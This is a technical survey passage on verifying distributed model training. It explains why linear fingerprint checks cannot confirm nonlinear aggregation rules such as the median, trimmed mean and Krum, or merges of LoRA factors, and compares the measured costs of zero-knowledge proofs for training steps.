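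## Mathematical limits for nonlinear rules and nonlinear networks

The fingerprint checks require a linear combining rule, meaning that the combined vector is a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients the verifier knows. With a nonlinear rule such as the median, the verifier cannot compute the fingerprint of the result from the fingerprints of the inputs. Nearly all neural networks are themselves nonlinear, in that their outputs do not change in proportion to their weights. The verifier can still check a weighted sum of their weights, but cannot compute the merged model's outputs from the outputs of the original models.

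### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Combiners use nonlinear rules because a weighted sum gives no protection against a bad contributor. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single contributor that knows the other updates can set any weighted sum to any value, as long as its own coefficient is not zero. For example, if two contributors send 4 and 7, a third can make the average 100 by sending 300 − 4 − 7 = 289. Researchers call such contributors Byzantine, meaning they may send anything and may work together.

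In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two rules that treat each entry of the updates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the contributors' values for that entry. The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole updates instead. With n contributors, of whom at most f are Byzantine, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it. It returns the update with the lowest score. A variant, multi-Krum, averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

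Suppose five contributors send the numbers 0, 1, 2, 4 and 100, and f = 1. The plain average is 21.4. The median is 2, and the trimmed mean with one value removed from each end is (1 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 2.33. Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4 are 5, 2, 5 and 13, and the score of 100 is above 18,000. Krum returns 1 because it has the lowest score.

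A verifier needs the exact definition of the rule, because definitions of Krum differ. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, count one more neighbour for each update. For the updates 0, 1, 2 and 4, counting three neighbours instead of two changes the scores to 21, 11, 9 and 29, so Krum returns 2 instead of 1. Two honest combiners who both announce that they use Krum can therefore publish different results.

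None of these rules completely removes the influence of bad inputs. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measure a rule's protection by a number κ. The squared distance between the aggregate and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. They show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of Byzantine ones. With three Byzantine contributors out of ten, this limit is 0.75.

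Practitioners often prefer multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues say that nobody had proved multi-Krum robust before their paper. In the same setting of ten contributors, their bounds put κ between 3 and about 7.8 for multi-Krum with m = 7, and their upper bound for Krum is about 10.2. These bounds limit the damage that bad inputs can do if the combiner applies the rule correctly, but they can't be used to check whether it did.

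### Why fingerprints cannot check a median

Take the simple fingerprint F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and two groups of three updates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| Fingerprints of the updates | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sum and its fingerprint | (1, 1), 2 | (2, 0), 2 |
| Median and its fingerprint | (0, 0), 0 | (1, 0), 1 |

The fingerprint of the sum is 2 in both groups, as linearity requires. The updates have fingerprints 1, 1 and 0 in both groups, but the fingerprint of the median is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so no formula on these fingerprints can check the median. With three contributors, the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is the median, so the example covers it too. Krum with f = 0 also returns different updates, (0, 0) for group A and (1, 0) for group B, if the update (0, 0) comes first in the list and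 ties go to the earliest update, as Blanchard and colleagues specify.

Choosing the vector r at random does not avoid this problem. With r = (3, 5), the updates (5, 0) and (0, 3) both have the fingerprint 15. If (5, 0) replaces (1, 0) and (0, 3) replaces (0, 1) in the table, the two groups again have the same input fingerprints, but their medians have the fingerprints 0 and 15. For any r, the updates (r₂, 0) and (0, r₁) have the same fingerprint, r₁r₂. Homomorphic hashes are also much shorter than the updates, so different updates with the same hash must exist, even though nobody can find a pair.

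This argument rules out only checks based on sums of fingerprints. A verifier who has all the updates can still recompute the median, and a combiner can give a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule. Such a proof has to establish comparisons between values, which those sums do not capture. For an odd number of contributors, it must show that each published entry is one of the values submitted for that position, that at least half of those values are no larger, and that at least half are no smaller.

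Krum requires the distance between every pair of updates. Ten contributors form 45 pairs, and each distance includes a squared difference for every weight, so the combiner computes 360 billion squared differences for a model with 8 billion weights.

Once the verifier knows which updates multi-Krum should select, an ordinary fingerprint check can confirm the result, because it is a plain average of those updates. The same check works for nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that Allouah and colleagues place before a robust rule to improve the rule's κ. Mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. The combiner has to prove that its lists of neighbours are right, but the averages over those lists are linear.

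The trimmed mean allows no such shortcut, because it may discard different contributors for every entry.

### Partial selections, ties and exact arithmetic

Combiners can build up a sum gradually as updates arrive, in any order. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, proves that this does not work for multi-Krum, which selects updates by score. Each score depends on all the updates, so a combiner that has kept only its current selection may have thrown away an update it needs later.

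In the Krum example, Krum returns 1 from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 100. If a sixth contributor then sends 5, each update has three neighbours. The update 1 now scores 11 and the update 2 scores 9, so Krum returns 2. A combiner that had kept only the 1 from the first five updates could not produce this answer. Gillespie's own proof uses six random vectors of 200 entries and shows that selecting from them in two stages gives a different set from selecting once.

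Gillespie also shows that multi-Krum is discontinuous. In the five-number example with m = 2, changing one input by 0.002 can move the result by about 1. The rule selects 1, while 0 and 2 tie for second place with a score of 5. If the contributor who sent 0 had sent 0.001, its score would be about 4.994 and the score of 2 about 4.996, so the rule would average 0.001 and 1 and return roughly 0.5. If the contributor had sent −0.001, the scores would be about 5.006 and 5, and the rule would average 1 and 2 to get 1.5.

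In general, if a change, however small, swaps one selected update for another, the aggregate moves by Δ/m, where Δ is the distance between the two updates.

This means a verifier cannot allow for rounding by accepting any result close to its own, as it can for sums. Gillespie computed 45 pairwise distances in floating point, adding up the entries of each in two different orders, and 39 of the totals differed. Near a tie, such differences can make two honest combiners select different updates. To accept both answers in the example, a verifier would have to tolerate an error of 1.

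The remedy is to use integers throughout. Each contributor writes its update in whole multiples of 1/65,536, signs it and sends it to all the nodes without using a central server. Each node sorts the updates by hash and runs multi-Krum in integer arithmetic, using the hashes to break ties. These operations are exact, so nodes with the same set of updates get the same bytes and can check their results by comparing 32-byte hashes. If a contributor signs two different updates for the same round, the two signatures prove the violation to anyone, and every node that receives them permanently excludes the contributor.

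Gillespie tested a prototype with 10 nodes, up to 3 of them faulty, and updates of 200 entries. All 16 checks passed. For three of them, Gillespie removed a different safeguard each time (tie-breaking by hash, randomness derived only from shared data, or integer arithmetic), and the check passed if the nodes' results diverged as predicted. The other checks covered cases including messages that arrived in different orders, a network split into three parts, and evidence of double signing that arrived after a node had computed its result.

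The tests ran on one machine. Gillespie argues that integer arithmetic gives the same result on any hardware, but has not measured this and reports no running times. The design verifies the aggregate by recomputing it from all the inputs. It also gives up the privacy of secure aggregation, because every node receives every update.

The protocol guarantees that honest nodes agree on a result, but not that the result is accurate. In a separate test with 16 contributors, three faulty ones concentrated their error in a single entry while staying about as far from the other updates as honest contributors do. Multi-Krum selected all three, and that entry of the result was off by about 2.3, an error that every honest node would reproduce.

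Rounding can also change which updates multi-Krum selects, though it did not do so in any of the 1,600 configurations that Gillespie tried. Comparing the gap between scores with the largest possible rounding error was enough to guarantee an unchanged selection in 95.5% to 100% of them, depending on the type of configuration. Gillespie leaves open how often an attacker could engineer a near-tie.

### Merge operators that depend on order

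An earlier preprint by Gillespie (2026), *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, examined 26 methods of merging models to see whether groups that merge in different orders arrive at the same model. For them to do so, a method that combines two models at a time should be commutative (the order of the two does not matter), associative (the grouping does not matter) and idempotent (merging a model with itself changes nothing). On small test matrices, 21 methods were commutative, 14 were idempotent and only one, the addition of task vectors, was associative. It was not idempotent, so no method had all three properties.

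A merging method can be linear without being associative. If a weight has the values 4, 7 and 1 in three models, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives (5.5 + 1) / 2 = 3.25. The other two groupings give 4 and 4.75. Each result is a weighted sum with a coefficient of one half for the last model and one quarter for each of the others, so a fingerprint check works if the verifier knows which model came last. Other methods, including SLERP and TIES, are both non-associative and nonlinear.

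In Gillespie's solution, the groups first exchange models until they all have the same set. Only then do they sort the set by hash and apply the merging method, deriving any random choices from the Merkle root of the set. In a simulation with 100 nodes and 20 message orders, every node got an identical result. The simulation used a single type of graphics processor, and the proof assumes that all nodes run the same software on equivalent hardware. The later preprint uses integer arithmetic instead of relying on that assumption.

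The experiments on real models also show how a tolerance can hide a difference. Gillespie tested pieces of the weight matrices of two language models, with 1.5 billion and 7.24 billion weights, and treated results within 0.00001 of each other as equal. The AdaMerging method seemed associative on 128 × 128 pieces of the smaller model but failed the associativity test on 512 × 512 pieces.

### Averaged weights and averaged outputs

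The remaining examples use the simplest combining rule, a plain average of weights, so the fingerprint check from the previous section fully applies. The difficulty in these examples comes instead from the network's nonlinearity.

Most networks pass intermediate values through a nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a network with one weight w might compute ReLU(wx). For the input x = 1, a model with w = 1 outputs 1, and a model with w = −1 outputs 0. The average of these outputs is 0.5, but averaging the weights gives w = 0, so the merged model outputs 0.

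Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models can greatly reduce accuracy. In *FREE-Merging*, Zheng and Wang (2024) compared merging methods on eight image-classification tasks. Eight copies of a vision model, each fine-tuned for one task, averaged 90.5% accuracy on their own tasks. A model with the plain average of their weights scored 65.8%. For a larger vision model, the figures were 94.2% and 79.6%. Honest merging can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy, so a verifier cannot infer cheating from the drop alone.

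### Products of low-rank factors

Low-rank adapters create a similar problem inside the weights. To fine-tune a large model, developers often freeze each weight matrix W and learn a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. This method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), greatly reduces the number of trained weights and the amount of data that contributors send.

The simplest way to combine adapters is to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately. If one contributor has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1, both products are 1, so both propose the same correction. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0.

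The formula in *FraQ* (2026) explains the error. For two contributors with equal weights, the product of the averages is

(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) / 4,

while the average of the products is (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) / 2. The cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ combine one contributor's factor with another's. In the example they are both −1 and cancel the two correct terms. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the errors accumulate over successive rounds of training and slow convergence.

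A fingerprint check can confirm that a combiner averaged the factors correctly, but not that the model received the average correction. If the stated rule is to average the products, the contributors need fingerprints of the products, which they can compute without forming the full matrices. Let u and v be random vectors modulo a prime p, and define the fingerprint of a correction BA as uᵀBAv. A contributor multiplies uᵀ by B and A by v, then multiplies the two short results together. These fingerprints are still additive. If the published average differs from the true one by a non-zero matrix E, then Ev is zero with probability at most 1/p, and if it is not zero, uᵀEv is zero with probability 1/p. An error therefore goes undetected with probability at most 2/p.

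The average of many products usually has a higher rank than each of them, so it does not fit in factors of the original size. *FraQ* stacks the contributors' factors side by side, which represents the average exactly, and then compresses the result. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) averages the products and compresses them with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest components. In that study's twelve adapted blocks, the compressed correction retained on average 94.6% of the singular-value energy, a measure of how much of the matrix was kept.

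The compression is nonlinear, but it comes after the averaging, so anyone who has the verified average can repeat it. A verifier should compare the products and not the factors, because the same correction can have many factorisations. In one dimension, for example, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ in sign but have the same product. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) describes a method that rotates each contributor's factors to bring them closer together before averaging. Like the change of sign in the example, the rotation leaves every product BA unchanged, but averaging the rotated factors still does not generally give the exact average correction.

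### Why querying the parents cannot confirm a merge

Without seeing any weights, a verifier cannot confirm a merge by comparing the parent models' answers with the merged model's, even if it tests every possible input. The reason is the order of the hidden units, the intermediate values inside a network.

A network with two hidden units that computes ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) returns the absolute value of x when its weights are (1, −1). It returns the same value when they are (−1, 1), because this only swaps the two units.

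Suppose two parents both return the absolute value of x. If both have the weights (1, −1), their average is (1, −1), and the merged model also returns the absolute value. If one has (1, −1) and the other (−1, 1), the average is (0, 0), and the merged model always returns 0. The parents' answers are the same in both cases but the correct merges differ, so no test that uses only those answers can determine what the merged model should return.

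A layer's ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the function the network computes, as long as the weights on both sides of the layer move with them. Models fine-tuned from one base start with their units in the same order, so their units are less likely to be mismatched. For models trained separately, a combiner may first rearrange the units of one model to match another.

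The rearrangement then becomes part of the rule. A verifier who checks the merge against the original weights will get a mismatch unless the combiner publishes the new order. An owner who has published a homomorphic hash of its model must also publish a hash of the rearranged weights, because the new hash can't be computed from the old one. If a combiner merges correctly and then shuffles the hidden units, the published model will produce the same outputs as the correct merge but fail every comparison of weights.

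### The exception of linearised fine-tuning

The merged model's outputs do follow from the parents' outputs if the models are linear in their weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) describes a way to train such models. It replaces the network f by its linear approximation around the base weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The output can still depend on x in a complicated way, but it depends linearly on the change in the weights. For parents θ₁ to θₙ, merged with coefficients λ₁ to λₙ into θ′, this gives

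f_lin(x; θ′) − f(x; θ₀) = λ₁(f_lin(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀)) + … + λₙ(f_lin(x; θₙ) − f(x; θ₀)).

The same ReLU network, with x = 1, can be linearised around a base weight of 0.5. Near that weight the output equals w, so the linearised network outputs w for every w. The parents with w = 1 and w = −1 then output 1 and −1, which average to 0, and the merged weight 0 also gives 0.

A verifier with access to the base model and the linearised parents can therefore predict the merged model's answer to any question. Each question acts as a linear fingerprint of the weights, with ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the vector r. But the gradient is not a uniformly random vector modulo a prime, so the 1/p guarantee does not apply. Like r, the questions must stay secret until the combiner has committed to the merged weights, and the verifier must allow for rounding.

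The exception applies only to models trained and run in linearised form. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* reports that these models merge better than ordinary fine-tuned models. They can still interfere with one another, because a task vector trained for one task may change the outputs on another. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during training to reduce this effect. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that an exact formula can be used to analyse the interference in linearised models, but not in ordinary ones. A linearised merge may therefore perform badly even when a verifier can predict it exactly.

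### Nonlinear steps before and after the sum

Many training systems combine a plain sum with a nonlinear step. How hard that step is to verify depends largely on whether it comes before or after the sum.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each weight's step. This is nonlinear, but if Adam runs on public sums that the verifier has already checked, anyone who knows the settings can repeat the calculation, as with DiLoCo's momentum, provided that everyone rounds in the same way. Yin and colleagues' algorithm has another step of this type, which moves the weights back into an allowed region if an update has taken them outside it.

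Whether Adam runs before or after averaging affects the result as well as the check. On its first step, Adam moves a weight by almost exactly the step size η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose two contributors have gradients of 3 and −1. If the combiner averages them to get 1 and then applies Adam, the weight moves by −η. If each contributor applies Adam and sends its own step, the steps are −η and +η, which average to 0. A verifier can confirm that average, but not that either contributor ran Adam correctly.

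Several common methods apply a nonlinear step to each update before summing the updates. Clipping shrinks an update that exceeds a limit, so that no contributor has too much influence. Sign compression sends only the sign of each entry, and top-k compression keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. For each method, the table shows two sets of updates whose sums are equal before the step and different after it.

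| Step before the sum | Original sum | First set of inputs and its result | Second set of inputs and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each value to at most 5 | 12 | 3 and 9 give 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 and 6 give 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Send only the sign | −3 | 1, 1 and −5 give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −1, −1 and −1 give −3 |
| Keep only the largest entry | (3, 4) | (3, 2) and (0, 2) give (3, 2) | (3, 0) and (0, 4) give (3, 4) |

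The sum of the original inputs therefore does not determine the result, and the verifier needs evidence about each input. The kind of evidence depends on who performs the nonlinear step. If the contributors clip their own updates, compress them, or round them to fixed point, the combiner still computes a plain sum of what it receives, and a fingerprint check covers that sum. Checking that the contributors performed their step correctly requires separate evidence about the inputs.

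A contributor can prove that the length of the update it sent is within the clipping limit, that every entry is 1 or −1, or that at most k entries are non-zero. These properties concern only the form of the update. To prove that the k entries it kept were the largest, the contributor must also commit to the original update and prove comparisons against the entries it dropped, but it could still have made up the original update.

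Some merging methods are nonlinear only in how they choose their coefficients. Zheng and Wang's method passes each task vector through a linear filter that removes its low-frequency part, then multiplies it by a coefficient. The coefficient depends on the inputs because it is the mean of that task vector divided by the sum of the means of all the task vectors. If each owner publishes the mean of its own task vector and proves it correct, anyone can calculate the coefficients, and what remains is a weighted sum.

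If the combiner clips or compresses the raw updates itself, it has to prove the comparisons for every contributor as part of its own computation. For top-k compression, these comparisons can involve every weight of every update.

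## Measured costs of cryptographic proofs for nonlinear steps

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the comparisons that fingerprints cannot. The prover may be a combiner, or a contributor proving its own training step. It runs the computation and produces a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that the result follows from the committed inputs. The verifier learns nothing else about those inputs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchain developers often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", even though a short proof need not hide anything.

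### Turning a computation into equations

Like the fingerprints, proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime p, a set called a finite field. The prover breaks the computation into additions and multiplications, which together form an arithmetic circuit, and writes an equation for each. It commits to all the intermediate values, called the witness, and proves that they satisfy the equations.

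Additions take almost no work to prove if the commitments are additive, like Pedersen commitments, because the verifier can combine the commitments without the prover's help. Each multiplication adds work because it has no such shortcut.

Most multiplications in a neural network belong to matrix products, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol proves long sums efficiently, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that most provers for large models use it. A sum of four numbers shows how it works. Suppose the prover has committed to 4, 7, 1 and 5 and claims that they add up to 17. It treats them as the values of

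f(x, y) = 4 − 3x + 3y + xy

at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Working modulo 101:

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 11 − 5x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 6 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, and computes g(10) = −39.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(10, y) = −26 + 13y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −26 − 13 = −39.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 6, and computes h(6) = 52. The prover opens its commitment to f at the point (10, 6), and the verifier checks that the value is 52.

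A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a false g in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false g agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 values of x. The prover gets one more chance at such a match in step 3, so a false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

### Comparisons, roots and rounding

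A finite field has no order. Modulo 101, −1 and 100 are the same number, so whether it is smaller than 5 depends on a convention the parties must agree on. Usually the lower half of the range counts as positive and the upper half as negative.

Even with this convention, a function such as ReLU has no short equation. Modulo 101, ReLU gives 0 for 51 inputs (zero and the 50 negative numbers). A non-zero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so a polynomial that computes ReLU must have degree at least 51. For a prime near 2⁶¹, the degree would exceed 10¹⁸. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving neural network training, treats activation functions such as ReLU as a central obstacle because proof systems do not support them directly.

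One solution is to write numbers in binary. To prove that a committed number lies between 0 and 15, the prover commits to four more values, b₃, b₂, b₁ and b₀, and proves that 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀ equals the number and that b(b − 1) = 0 for each value b. A product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so each b must be 0 or 1. For example, 13 passes with the bits 1101, since 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13, but −1, which is 100 modulo 101, fails because the sum cannot exceed 15. The verifier sees only commitments, so it learns that the number is in range but not its value.

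This is a range proof, and the range must be well below the prime. Seven bits can represent values up to 127, so 100 would pass as 1100100.

Range proofs cover the other operations too:

- To prove that 13 is at least 9, the prover shows that the difference, 4, fits in four bits. A prover who claimed that 9 is at least 13 would need four bits for −4, which is 97 modulo 101.
- Rounding in a merge leaves a remainder between 0 and D − 1, where D is the common denominator. For D = 3, the prover shows that both ρ and 2 − ρ fit in two bits.
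- For a square root, the prover finds the root by any method and proves only that it is right. The root of 30, rounded down, is 5 because 30 − 5² and 6² − 1 − 30 are both in range.

Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 multiplication equations, one for each bit. Krum, which returns the update closest to its neighbours, may therefore be easier to prove than the trimmed mean, although it needs more arithmetic. With ten contributors and 8 billion weights, Krum adds up 360 billion squared differences, and sumcheck is well suited to such sums of products. It then needs only about a hundred comparisons, among 45 distances and ten scores. The trimmed mean needs roughly ten comparisons per weight, or 80 billion, which take about 2.6 trillion multiplication equations.

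### Lookup tables

Most recent systems use lookup tables instead of breaking values into bits. The parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the table simply lists the numbers from 0 to 7, and the prover used 3, 5 and 3. It commits to these values and to the number of times it used each entry. The verifier then picks a random β, and the prover shows that

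1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 3) = 2/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5).

If the prover had used 9, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal, except at a few values of β. To look up a pair, the prover first combines the pair's two parts into one number, using another random number.

According to Xia and colleagues, the cost grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table. A single table therefore cannot cover a wide range of inputs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, has to prove exponentials for softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. It splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit in its own table of 65,536 entries. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so multiplying the five results gives the exponential of the original input.

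### Proving a plain sum

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, applied a general proof system to the simplest combining rule. Each contributor computes a Pedersen commitment to its update, signs it, and sends the server the update, the commitment's random number, the commitment and the signature. The server adds the updates and proves three statements:

- each commitment contains the update that the server used
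- the total is the sum of those updates
- each signature belongs to the named contributor.

The contributors check the proof before they start the next round. In a second version, blockchain operators check it for them and never see the model. Checking the proof reveals a server that drops, replaces or invents updates, assuming the contributors know which public keys belong in the round. The server receives the updates unencrypted, so it can read them.

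A general proof is worth computing only when the combiner does something other than add. When it only adds, a contributor can check the total using the signed commitments and the sum of their random numbers, which the server knows. The contributor needs that sum even if the server supplies a proof, because otherwise it cannot check that the published total matches the commitments.

### Robust rules under a shared mask

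Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, apply Krum, the trimmed mean and other robust rules without proving comparisons. Their system, PRoVeFL, uses several servers and a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The parties jointly generate a secret random number r in encrypted form. Each contributor encrypts its update, multiplies it by the encrypted r and sends the result to the servers in parts. The servers compute what the rule requires, such as distances, on the encrypted values and jointly decrypt the results, which are still masked. They sort and select after decryption, when comparisons take little computation.

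This works because the rules do not depend on scale. Take the updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and 100 from the earlier example, and let r be 7. The masked values are 0, 7, 14, 28 and 700. Every Krum score grows by a factor of 49, the first four from 5, 2, 5 and 13 to 245, 98, 245 and 637, so Krum still selects the second update. The trimmed mean drops 0 and 700 and averages the rest to about 16.3, which is 7 times the correct 2.33. FLTrust, another rule that Kasyap and colleagues support, weights each update by how closely its direction matches that of a trusted update, which the servers compute from a small clean dataset. Multiplying an update by a positive number does not change its direction.

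A shared mask also reveals the ratios between values and which values are zero. Anyone who sees masked values of 7, 14 and 28 knows that the originals are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. If a contributor colludes with a server, they can divide the contributor's masked value by its true value to get the multiplier r, then unmask every value that shares it. Contributors can't have separate masks, because the comparison works only if all their values for an entry have the same multiplier. The trimmed mean is more exposed than Krum because it sorts the entries themselves, while Krum needs only distances. Kasyap and colleagues state that updates stay private unless all the servers collude. For the masked values, that guarantee would also have to cover collusion between a server and a contributor.

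PRoVeFL verifies that the servers selected the right updates and added them correctly, as long as at least one server is honest. An outsider must trust that one is, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would convince someone who trusts none of them. PRoVeFL's encryption scheme, CKKS, is approximate, so its errors, like rounding errors, can change which updates Krum selects when candidates are nearly tied.

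Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust between servers. According to their comparison, PRoVeFL also verifies the aggregation, which neither Prio nor ELSA does, so it offers more with less computation. However, the shared mask reveals ratios.

### Whole training steps

A contributor can also prove that it computed its update by training on committed data. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe earlier protocols as proving the entire iterative process, starting from the data and a random seed. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), works this way. The prover commits to a dataset and a model, then trains by gradient descent on small batches without fixing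 the number of iterations in advance. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. They add that proofs of differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to protect individual examples, can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

VeriLoRA proves low-rank (LoRA) fine-tuning of large language models. The proof covers the forward pass (computing the output), the backward pass (computing the gradient) and the update of the small adapter matrices. Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 processor with 80 GB of memory, using a batch size of one. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. The commitments, timed separately, took 156 to 554 seconds. Proving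 and commitments together took 4.6 minutes for the smallest model and 13.4 minutes for the slowest.

Xia and colleagues reran VeriLoRA on the same type of processor. Their study shares an author with the original, so it is not an independent check. Proving a step took 38 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model with an input of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds. Verification took 12 to 47 seconds, several times longer than in the original paper.

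These figures are hard to reconcile with others from the same study. Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM, an earlier system that proves only the forward pass, at 47.8 seconds for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. Yet VeriLoRA apparently proved a forward pass, a backward pass and an update for a model of the same size and input length in 253 seconds. They also report that this proof took 11,100 times as long as the ordinary training step, which would make that step 0.023 seconds long. But the forward pass alone takes about 29 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.09 seconds at its peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Some of the timings may therefore cover only part of the network. Until another group repeats the measurements, the VeriLoRA times are best treated as optimistic.

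Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim much faster proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with 2,048 tokens. Their system also combines the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate of about 4 to 6 MB, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. But Xia and colleagues could not find the model size in the paper, and the proof times are hard to interpret without it.

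Even the optimistic proving times are long for distributed training. A worker fine-tuning adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model might take 30 local steps between exchanges, as in the DiLoCo experiments described earlier. At 253 seconds per step, proving one round would take 2.1 hours, even with only one example per batch.

### Where the proving time goes

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs are so much slower than the computations they cover. AI processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems often use numbers of about 256 bits. The witness is also far larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value and every lookup. For one VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB card only because it handles one layer at a time.

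The prover then has to commit to all this data. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) coefficients. If the time grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, a vector of 8 billion weights would take nearly four hours, not including the time to check any comparisons.

No single operation dominated the running time of all six provers tested. For VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 46.7% of the time with 64 tokens and 26.1% with 2,048. Opening the fixed base weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the time to open the intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Lookups took between 27% and 39% of VeriLoRA's time. In zkLLM with 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model in field arithmetic to produce the witness took the largest share of the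 time, at 44%.

Software optimization has not yet helped much. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. They also found that the code, a reworked version of the public release, still accepted a proof after they had altered the model's weights. Running times for such code include most of the work of a proof, but the proof does not yet guarantee what a verifier wants to know.

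The table gives the largest model for each system, with costs as reported by its developers unless marked otherwise. VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues review, proves that a trainer clipped its gradients and added the promised noise.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Input | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | A low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | One example | One A100, 80 GB | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |
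| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues | The same | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One A100, 80 GB | 327 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | The same | Not reported | 2,048 tokens | Two to four 80 GB processors | 16.8–31.2 s |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise in a training step | 11.2 million | One example | One processor core | 0.34–8.5 s |
| zkLLM | A forward pass | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One A100, 40 GB | 803 s |
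| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | The main operations of a forward pass | 13 billion | 512 tokens | One A100, 40 GB | 131 s |

A company called Attestable claims to have gone further by producing proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model while it generates 53 tokens per second on one H100 processor. The claim comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed, and it applies to running a model, not training one.

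### Proving what a checkpoint achieves

Proving every training step takes more work the longer the training lasts. Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving a statement about the finished model instead. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the value it reports. The auditor learns that value but not the weights.

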